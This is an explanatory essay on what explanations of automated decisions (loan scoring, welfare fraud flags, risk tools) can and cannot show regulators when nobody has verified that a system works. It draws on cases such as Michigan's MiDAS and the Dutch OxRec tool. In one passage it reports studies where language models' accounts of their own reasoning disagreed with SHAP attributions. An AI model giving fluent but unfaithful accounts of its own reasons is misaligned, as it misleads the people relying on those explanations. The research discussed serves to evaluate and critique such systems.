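# What explanations of automated decisions can tell regulators when no one has shown that the system works

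## Automated decisions, explanations and what regulators use them for

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, together with the procedure around it. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sift job applications, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Many contain a model too complicated for anyone to follow, so lawmakers, regulators and researchers have asked for explanations, meaning accounts of why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. A regulator can learn from an explanation what a decision was based on. Whether the system works is a separate question, and in many deployments nobody has shown that it does.

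### From a person's data to a decision

A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on things it can record, called features, such as income and existing debt. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lays out the steps that follow. The model, the part of the system that turns data into a score, estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender chooses a threshold and refuses anyone whose estimate falls below it. Some applicants above the threshold will default and some below it would have repaid, so the lender is also choosing which mistakes to accept. Errors can also enter earlier, because the recorded features may be wrong and the estimate is limited by what the developers could extract from past loans.

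*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines AI decisions to include both those where the system's output takes effect by itself and those where an official weighs it along with other information. The law can be narrower. In the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), also a draft, "automated decision-making" covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The wider definition is more useful for asking whether systems work, because a bad score can get an application rejected even when a loan officer signs the letter.

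The organisation that supplies a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. A bank that buys one may know little about it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over providers or deployers. An auditor examines a system against stated criteria and is not part of the team that built it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that a system does not have to be transparent or explainable to be audited. For example, an auditor can run a thousand old cases through a system and count the errors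 without seeing how it works.

### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender uses a crude rule to score applicants and reads the score as a percentage chance of repayment. Everyone starts with 40 points. The rule adds 1 point for every £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 2 for every £1,000 of existing debt, and adds 3 for every year in the current job. The lender requires a score of at least 80. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and five years in her job scores 40 + 30 − 20 + 15 = 65, so the lender turns her down.

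This rule is an interpretable model. A person can follow it from input to output, so the rule is its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind, and that complicated models are seldom much more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), however, gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, now dominate credit benchmarks by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up. Nobody can read such a model directly, so its explanations have to come afterwards from a separate method. These are usually called post hoc explanations. The crude rule is still useful for showing what these methods do, because the arithmetic is short.

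Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a score among the features. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score of a reference group into one contribution per feature. For a linear rule with independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). Say the average applicant earns £42,000, owes £5,000 and has three years in the job, which gives a score of 81.

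| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £42,000 | +1 per £1,000 | −12 |
| Existing debt | £10,000 | £5,000 | −2 per £1,000 | −10 |
| Years in job | 5 | 3 | +3 per year | +6 |

The contributions add up to −16, which takes the score from the average of 81 to 65. In a model where features interact (debt might count for more when income is low), each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. SHAP therefore averages each contribution over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff. The lender's threshold of 80 is not part of the calculation, so SHAP accounts for the difference between 81 and 65 but does not explain why 65 was too low.

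LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar list in a different way. It creates many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple formula to the results. Fitted to amounts in pounds and years, the formula for the crude rule would have weights close to the rule's own. For a complicated model, the formula holds only for applicants similar to this one, and a different applicant might get a different formula.

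A counterfactual explanation names a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example, which happens to fit the rule exactly, is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Software can find such explanations by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision, without access to the model's internals. Usually more than one change would work. Debts of £2,500 would also have brought this applicant to 80, and so would ten years in the job. Someone has to choose which of these to tell her, and they can't simply pick the smallest change, because there is no agreed way to compare pounds of debt with years of employment. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope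 of Contestability*, question the idea of a most similar case for this sort of reason.

A global summary describes how a model behaves across everyone it scores. It might show, for example, that income affects scores most and debt second. Developers can produce one by averaging attributions over many applicants or by fitting a simpler model to the original model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select a small set of representative cases and explain each one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators care most about global summaries, while customers want to know about their own cases. Rudin would rather call many of these products "summaries of predictions" than explanations, because a simpler model can match the original's outputs while using quite different features.

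The newest kind of explanation is prose written by a language model. In the loan example of *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a conventional model does the scoring, SHAP produces the contributions, and a language model turns them into a reply to the applicant. The refused applicant above might read that her income was lower than a typical borrower's and her debts were higher. In other cases the language model also does the scoring. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues gave three small open models the details of real loans from the American platform LendingClub and asked each for a probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. They also asked the models which way each feature pushed the result. The models' accounts of their own reasons often disagreed with SHAP attributions for the same models. This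 fits the conclusion of *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) that language models are better at wording another method's attributions than at working out attributions themselves. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what the model did and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and fluent prose can easily be plausible without being faithful.

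### One outcome, or the process behind it

All of these except the global summary explain a single decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from explaining a decision system, which it compares to explaining how to bake a cake by laying out the steps without referring to any particular cake. When people ask about a decision, they generally want the reasons for that outcome. The paper reduces their requests to three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases come out differently? Attribution addresses the first question and counterfactuals address the second, while the third requires comparing files.

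The ICO makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result in a particular case, so for the loan it would mention income and debt. A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance in the design and use of the system, so it would cover who built the model, which past loans they trained it on and how they tested it.

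The ICO applies the distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Safety and performance explanations include the accuracy rate at testing, any validation against outside data, and monitoring after launch. Here the ICO uses "explanation" more broadly than most computer scientists do. An accuracy rate comes from comparing outputs with the truth and cannot be calculated from SHAP values. The ICO also accepts that an organisation may not need to give every person every type of explanation, so an applicant can receive a full rationale with no information about accuracy.

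### What people want explanations for

Engineers want explanations for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will be less accurate on text from outside this dataset.

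An applicant may want to contest the decision. For Huang and Grote, contestability means giving people information they can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They consider the information good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. Suppose the lender recorded debts of £10,000 when the applicant owes £1,000. With the correct figure she scores 83, which gives her grounds to contest the decision.

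She may instead want advice on how to succeed next time, which researchers call recourse. The £45,000 counterfactual suits this purpose. Huang and Grote describe contesting a decision as adversarial, because the applicant starts out suspecting that something went wrong. Recourse is cooperative, since she assumes the decision was properly made and asks what she should change.

Regulators mostly want to check what decisions are based on. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that society often prescribes what a decision-maker must consider, such as a child's interests in a custody case, or must not consider, such as race in a criminal prosecution. A list of the factors used in a decision helps an official see whether the decision-maker complied. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors also expect firms to explain the models behind critical activities, so that supervisors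 can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firms to account.

### The functionality assumption

Explanations serve some of these purposes much better than others when the system does not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) begin with systems that failed, among them Michigan's MIDAS, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. They argue that much of the writing on AI policy nonetheless makes an unstated "functionality assumption" that deployed systems work as intended. They write that explanations can help a regulator investigate whether a system works, but that people typically want them for checking the basis for decisions "while assuming the systems work as intended".

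Debugging needs no such assumption, because the engineer is looking for failures. Contesting a decision may or may not need it. The applicant with the misrecorded debt accepts the lender's rule when she asks the lender to rerun it on the right number. If she argues instead that years in a job have nothing to do with repaying a loan, she is challenging the rule itself, and Raji and colleagues think a right to contest likely extends that far. She will have trouble proving her claim, because the evidence is in the records of thousands of other borrowers. Huang and Grote therefore place the burden of showing that the model is reliable on developers and the authorities that use it, and rely on experts to examine its track record.

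Advice on how to get a different decision depends entirely on the assumption that the system works. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that good recourse changes both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. If income predicts repayment, earning £15,000 more may do both. If it does not, she may spend years raising her income and improve only her score. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. Their example is someone who thinks Capricorns are more trustworthy. A lender with that belief could accurately tell applicants that a different birth date would have got them the loan, even if birth dates don't predict repayment.

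Only some checks on the grounds for a decision depend on whether the model works. Where the law forbids lenders to refuse people because of their race, the ban applies however well race might predict default, so a regulator looking for a forbidden ground doesn't need to know whether the model works. A regulator approving permitted grounds does. An official may read that income, debt and time in the job led to a refusal and see nothing wrong with it, but has good reason to let the decision stand only if those features, weighted as the model weights them, separate people who repay from people who don't.

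It is hard to say how widely regulators make this leap. Raji and colleagues base their argument on policy documents and scholarship, not a count of what regulators request, and they name exceptions, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for software that serves as a medical device. Bank supervision is arguably another exception. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from five countries, all of which cover validation as well as documentation, and international standards for the models that set banks' capital require good predictive power. A supervisor who gets test results along with an explanation can compare the two. The problem is most serious when a system is unverified, meaning that nobody has shown either that it works or that it fails in the setting where it is used. The lender in the example could supply an accurate table of contributions,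 an accurate £45,000 counterfactual and an accurate, courteous letter without ever having checked its scores against who repaid.

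## What it means for a decision system to work

Showing that a decision system works requires evidence for four separate claims. The first is that the software does what its specification says (correct implementation). The second is that it predicts its target in the population where the deployer uses it (predictive performance). The third is that the target represents what the decision is about (construct validity). The fourth is that decisions made with the system are better than decisions made without it (benefit in use). Each claim needs its own evidence because a system can meet some and fail others. Checking the lender's scores against who repaid would be a good start, but it would not establish all four.

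Raji and colleagues looked for a single definition of functionality and found a problem with each of the three they considered. Defining it as fitness for intended use doesn't account for intended uses that are impossible. Requiring only that a system meet its vendor's claims is too lenient, because a vendor can choose a specification that doesn't solve the customer's problem. Requiring it to meet every stakeholder's expectations is too broad, because that includes wider ethical complaints about AI. They catalogued the ways systems fail instead. Splitting the question into four doesn't remove these difficulties, but it lets a regulator ask a provider which claims it has evidence for.

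### Following the specification

To check that a system is implemented correctly, someone has to compare the software with its specification, for instance by working out some cases by hand and seeing whether the software gives the same answers. In 2018 the Dutch probation service began using a faulty implementation of OxRec, a formula that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend from facts such as age, criminal record and income. Probation officers weighed the result in their advice to prosecutors and judges. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate reported three faults in the software and concluded that it had made no correct predictions since the service adopted it. According to the inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), formulas had been swapped. Simulations suggest that a correct version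 would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one. The inspectorate did not examine how far the wrong scores changed the officers' advice or the courts' decisions.

The formula was public, and the inspectorate calls its workings relatively simple. Anyone could have followed the published version from input to output while the software calculated something else.

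### Predicting the target in the place of use

Evidence that a system predicts well comes from comparing its outputs with what later happened in cases from the deployer's own population, because results from elsewhere can mislead. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the American health software company Epic released in 2017. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version. A model can perform worse than claimed because the patients are different, even if its code has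 no faults.

A large training set does not ensure that a system works where it is used. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding which defendants to detain before trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. Thresholds that made sense for the training data therefore lead courts there to detain too many people.

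A further difficulty is that lenders have repayment data only on people who got loans, as Wang and colleagues point out about Upstart, an American lending company. The lender in the earlier example will never learn whether the applicant it refused at 65 points would have repaid. Its records give some evidence of whether the score works, but they can only show how well it ranks the borrowers the lender accepted.

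### Choosing the right target

Many decisions are about things that cannot be observed, such as a patient's need for care. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as this need, and the measurable quantity that stands in for it. Its main medical example is the models that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes with extra resources. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, so a sick person who has trouble getting treatment may have low costs and appear healthy. In an analysis the paper discusses, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in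 health. Even with no bugs and accurate cost predictions, such a model would still select the wrong patients.

No single test establishes construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether the measurements look plausible, whether they cover the whole construct and nothing else, and whether they agree with validated measures. They also ask whether the measurements track things they shouldn't, whether they predict related facts that the model left out, whether they support what is already known about the construct, and what happens when people use them. A measure should also be stable. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe his teaching changed that much.

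Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. The eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined have the same gap between construct and target. One county's child welfare tool, for example, predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals to the authorities as a stand-in for maltreatment. Some mismatch is unavoidable, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. A regulator can still ask a provider what the target is, what it stands for, and who is likely to be harmed by the mismatch.

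### Making better decisions

Liu, Raji and colleagues observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. The people who deploy them, however, want better outcomes. Showing that a system improves outcomes requires comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it.

An accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't keep her if she is leaving because she is moving to another city. A lender that charges risky borrowers more makes them less likely to repay, and the resulting defaults seem to confirm the score. Sometimes a prediction is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues, who defend the use of prediction in policy, give the example of a person deciding whether to carry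 an umbrella, who needs only a forecast because carrying it has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues discuss this example and say they have found no real policy problem like it.

In one of their medical cases, the other three claims could hold while this one failed. A model for predicting hospital readmission learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Their risk was lower because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

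The size of the benefit also depends on what the system would replace. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple formula with two features was nearly as accurate, although COMPAS had access to 137. A court could therefore find COMPAS more accurate than chance and still gain little by using it instead of the two-feature formula.

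Because the system includes the procedure around the software, a deployer can lose the system's advantages without changing the model. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how this happened at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority. HMRC wanted to find people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit, so it had its records matched with airline data. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that a claimant was still employed in Britain, and dropped 12% of the matches for that reason. In 61% of the enquiries they opened, the claimant was ineligible, compared with 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks.

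HMRC's pilot produced decent evidence about a procedure that HMRC stopped using when it rolled the system out in August 2025. The rollout used temporary staff. HMRC judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. It also searched five years of travel instead of one. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border appeared never to have returned. The share of investigated matches that turned out to be ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. But the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without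 warning.

### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan system that made automated findings of unemployment benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, failed in several ways. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, fixed chains of if-then rules that the state's unemployment agency had written. When the wages an employer reported didn't fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, got a default finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the person also said she hadn't meant to give false information. Patti Jo Cahoo, who didn't answer a questionnaire on her online account, got a bill for $34,475, including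 a $28,380 penalty.

In all of this, the software did what the agency had specified. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major glitch in importing data, so the software may also have had implementation faults. The deeper problem was construct validity, because fraud requires intent and the court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine it. The system used an unanswered questionnaire as a proxy for intent.

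The agency also misread wages. Employers reported them by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, her pay would average $600 a week over the quarter, and she would seem to have been working while she claimed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this practice accounted for 72% of the reversals among the cases reviewed in the first months of that year, all of which had involved staff to some degree.

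The familiar 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only a reviewed part of 53,633 flagged cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, or about 34,000, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been tolerable at finding overpayments, but its job was to find fraud. The lower reversal rate for investigators suggests that human involvement helped, though their cases may have been different to begin with, and 44% is still very bad. The court notes that staff could apply the same logic trees by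 hand, which limits the errors their involvement could correct.

### A catalogue of failures

Raji and colleagues sort failures into four groups by where they arise.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No data could support the prediction, or the necessary data don't exist | Predicting crime from police records, which omit unreported crimes |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safeguards | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand |
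| Post-deployment failures | Conditions, attackers or users differ from what the developers expected | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the product does | ScaleFactor's bookkeeping "AI", much of whose work accountants did by hand |

Raji and colleagues' most extreme example of an impossible task is inferring criminality from a face, which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could do "with no racial bias". Such a classifier might follow its specification perfectly and separate new photographs labelled "criminal" from the others with high accuracy. But the labels presumably come from arrests or convictions, which depend on whom the police stop and whom the courts convict. The Coalition for Critical Technology argued in an open letter that such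 bias in the category itself is the only plausible link between appearance and criminality. If that is right, no accuracy figure could show that the system works, and a very high one would be a reason to check whether the two sets of photographs came from different cameras. Raji and colleagues concede that arguments of this kind can rest on contested claims, and that critics may need evidence of other failures to get a product withdrawn.

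The catalogue rests on 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. Raji and colleagues took them from a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped to compile, keeping those where the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. The sample shows that failures are varied and can be serious. But the share of cases kept, about 35%, is not a failure rate for AI systems, because systems that work without incident seldom cause controversy, and neither do systems whose failures go unnoticed. OxRec, for example, gave wrong scores for about seven years before the inspectorate found the faults. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of deployments, including uncontroversial ones, and a check on each.

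### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS and Upstart's lending model fit this definition, but MiDAS does not, because it applied handwritten rules to past claims. Predictive optimization is understandably attractive because human judgment is inconsistent, bureaucratic rules are crude, and a policymaker who adopts whatever predicts best seems to avoid an argument about values.

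Four of their seven objections concern problems already discussed: predictions that don't tell anyone what to do, targets that miss the construct, populations that differ from the training data, and limits on how predictable people's lives are. The fifth is that systems perform differently for different groups in ways that better data cannot fix. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both cannot also have equal false positive rates. Another objection is that handling appeals properly uses up the savings that justified automation. The remaining one concerns strategic behaviour. For example, in an imaginary state that grants driving licences by predicted accident risk, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores.

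Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. Their evidence supports their objections better than it supports this presumption of illegitimacy. They chose eight systems from 47 because the decisions were important and the systems widespread, and for some combinations of system and objection they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, often because developers had disclosed little. They also grant that governments rarely test the effects of the bureaucratic rules that these systems replace. A defender could fairly ask why only the new systems have to be justified. Still, the objections are specific enough to put to a provider one at a time, and a provider with a good system should be able to answer most of them.

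### Whether "working" is too contested to verify

People disagree about what it means for a system to work, which can make it hard to verify that one does. Wang and colleagues note that for most applications there is no consensus on how accurate a system must be, or on how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They want people to argue about values openly and to acknowledge that this is what they are doing.

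Raji and colleagues accept the objection that expectations of a product vary with who is judging, but reply that claims about performance are still often easier to measure than ethical ones. Their reply is strongest for implementation, where people rarely disagree. OxRec's swapped formulas, for example, are wrong under any theory of justice. With prediction, people may dispute whether an AUC of 0.63 is good enough, but they can agree that it is 0.63 and that Epic had claimed more. The objection is strongest against claims of benefit. HMRC's rollout saved an estimated £60 million but also stopped payments to thousands of families entitled to them, and reasonable people will weigh those effects differently. Even there, part of the apparent dispute over values was due to missing data, since HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment.

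### Unverified and broken systems

A broken system is one that someone has shown to fail, while an unverified system may be excellent. The Dutch probation service had both kinds. Besides OxRec, it used three tools for assessing male sex offenders, and the inspectorate found no coding faults in any of them. Researchers had validated one, STATIC-99R, on Dutch offenders, though with data from 1995 to 2002. Nobody had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population, so it is unclear whether they work there. The inspectorate reflected this distinction in its verdicts, concluding that the service did not use OxRec responsibly and did not use the other three tools in a *demonstrably* responsible way.

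The label "unverified" applies to a particular claim about a system in a particular place. STABLE-2007 has passed a check of its implementation, but its predictions have not yet been checked in the Netherlands. A lack of complaints does not verify a system either. OxRec would have looked no worse than unverified until the inspectorate examined the software in 2025.

Acting on unverified results can do as much damage as acting on wrong ones. Raji and colleagues describe how the UK's Home Office dealt with suspected cheating in English tests that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else, and marked 58% of 58,459 tests invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results, and began cancelling visas before getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. Experts later put the error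 rate between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, about 340 to 10,000 accusations were wrong.

### Capable models and particular deployments

Raji and colleagues' 2022 description of AI's abilities is now out of date. They cited a language model in Google search that mistook advice on what *not* to do during a seizure for advice on what to do, and they thought it uncontroversial that fears of losing control of AI were far from being realised. By late 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Some of the failures in the catalogue would be easy to avoid with such models. For example, a model might well have found OxRec's swapped formulas if someone had asked it to compare the software with the published version.

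None of the failures in Michigan, the Netherlands or the HMRC rollout happened because the model wasn't capable enough. A more capable model of health costs will predict them more accurately and still pass over people who couldn't get treatment. No model can detect a land border crossing that nobody recorded. A provider who offers benchmark scores as proof faces the question of construct validity again, because a benchmark score is also a stand-in for something else. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says that construct validity has had little attention in AI evaluation. It cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

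## Why an explanation does not show that a decision is right

Many people hope that an explanation will show whether a decision was right. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Policymakers share this hope. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary by Jessica Newman, cites a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. The first goal it lists for explainable AI is to give users confidence that a system is an effective tool for its purpose. Newman thinks explanations will earn trust only alongside testing, evaluation and accountability. A short argument shows why they can't do it alone:

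1. An explanation describes the model, for example by listing the features that produced a score or naming a change that would have altered it.
2. Apart from correct implementation, whether a system works depends on how the model's outputs relate to the world.
3. A description of the model alone does not settle that relation, because the same model can be accurate in one place and useless in another.
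4. So even a faithful explanation leaves open whether the system works.

Correct implementation is an exception because an inspector can check it without looking at outcomes. An inspector who compared a faithful account of what the Dutch OxRec software calculated with the published formula would have found the swapped formulas.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple rule that makes its own predictions. Let y be what is true of a person, ŷ the system's prediction, and ỹ the prediction that follows from the explanation. They call the explanation faithful if ỹ equals ŷ for the person's data and for slightly altered versions of it. The system is accurate if ŷ equals y. Since this definition of faithfulness does not involve y, an explanation can be completely faithful to a false prediction.

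### One rule in two worlds

Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 commit fraud. An official has written a rule that flags the 1,000 people with three or more changes of address on file. This example has two versions with the same claimants, files and rule, which differ only in who commits the fraud.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudsters among them | 150 (15%) | 20 (2%) |
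| Fraudsters among the other 9,000 | 50 (0.6%) | 180 (2%) |
| Reason for each flag | Three or more address changes | Three or more address changes |

In world A, a flagged claimant is seven and a half times as likely to be a fraudster as the average claimant. In world B, the rule is no better than picking 1,000 claimants at random. The explanations are identical in both worlds, and all of them are true. A claimant with four address changes learns that the agency flagged her because of them and would not have done so if she had had only two. SHAP would attribute the whole result to address changes. A global summary would restate the rule, which is about as interpretable as a model can be. To find out which world it is in, the agency has to investigate some people. If it investigated 100 flagged claimants chosen at random, it could expect to find about 15 fraudsters in world A and 2 in world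 B.

Even in world A, 850 of the flagged claimants are innocent, so the rule may be a decent way to choose whom to check, but it would not justify stopping anyone's payments. In world B, the agency correctly flags 20 people, but only by luck.

World A can also turn into world B while the rule stays the same. If fraudsters learn what triggers a flag, they can stop reporting their third move. The agency's explanations would still be true of everyone it flagged, even if the rule became useless. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) says that disclosing how a system decides is risky when three conditions hold together: people have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and there is a gap between what the algorithm measures and the outcome it is meant to achieve. The address rule meets all three. The article recommends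 that regulators in such cases inspect the algorithm themselves instead of requiring disclosure to the people it governs, though it acknowledges that this has drawbacks.

Knowing how developers trained a model can give us a reason to think we are in world A. Most modern models learn their rules from data, so a model trained on past fraud cases would presumably use address changes only if they went along with fraud in those cases. But a list of features doesn't include how the model was trained. The past cases may also come from a different population, or they may record whom the agency chose to investigate.

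### What the reader already knows

The argument is about what a description of the model shows *alone*. Officials also know things about fraud, lending or medicine, and this knowledge can turn an explanation into evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(works | reason) = P(reason | works) × P(works) ÷ [P(reason | works) × P(works) + P(reason | fails) × P(fails)]

Suppose an official knows nothing about a system and thinks it equally likely to work or to fail. Its explanation will look either reasonable or absurd, and she puts the chance that it looks reasonable at 0.9 if the system works and 0.6 if it fails. The second figure is above zero because developers of bad systems also tend to choose features that sound relevant. If the explanation looks reasonable, the probability that the system works rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. An absurd explanation has a chance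 of 0.1 if the system works and 0.4 if it fails, so it lowers the probability to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2.

The absurd reason changes her confidence in the system three times as much as the reasonable one does. With these numbers, explanations are better evidence that a system fails than that it works, because failing systems often give reasonable-looking reasons and working systems seldom give absurd ones. This result depends on the likelihoods chosen and doesn't hold for explanations in general.

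| Situation | Chance of the expected kind of reason if the system works | Chance if it fails | Probability of working after seeing it | Probability after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing systems often look reasonable | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Working systems often look strange too | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| The reason is hard to hit on by accident | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

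In the last row, the explanation can give much stronger evidence that the system works than that it fails. For example, it might show that a medical model has learned an intricate relationship between dose and response that pharmacologists already knew but nobody had built into the model. A failing model would rarely learn such a relationship. Not finding the relationship would prove little, since a working model might predict well by other means.

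The official's conclusion also depends on her starting estimate. If she had begun at 10%, perhaps because similar systems had a bad record, the reasonable-looking reason in the first row would have raised her estimate only to 14%. She cannot make up the difference by reading more letters. Once she knows that the agency flags people for three address changes, a second letter giving the same reason is equally likely whether or not the rule works, so it adds no evidence that the rule works. For the same reason, she cannot use the explanations to distinguish between worlds A and B, where the rule is fixed, although what she knows about fraudsters' moving habits may make one world more probable.

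### Strange reasons

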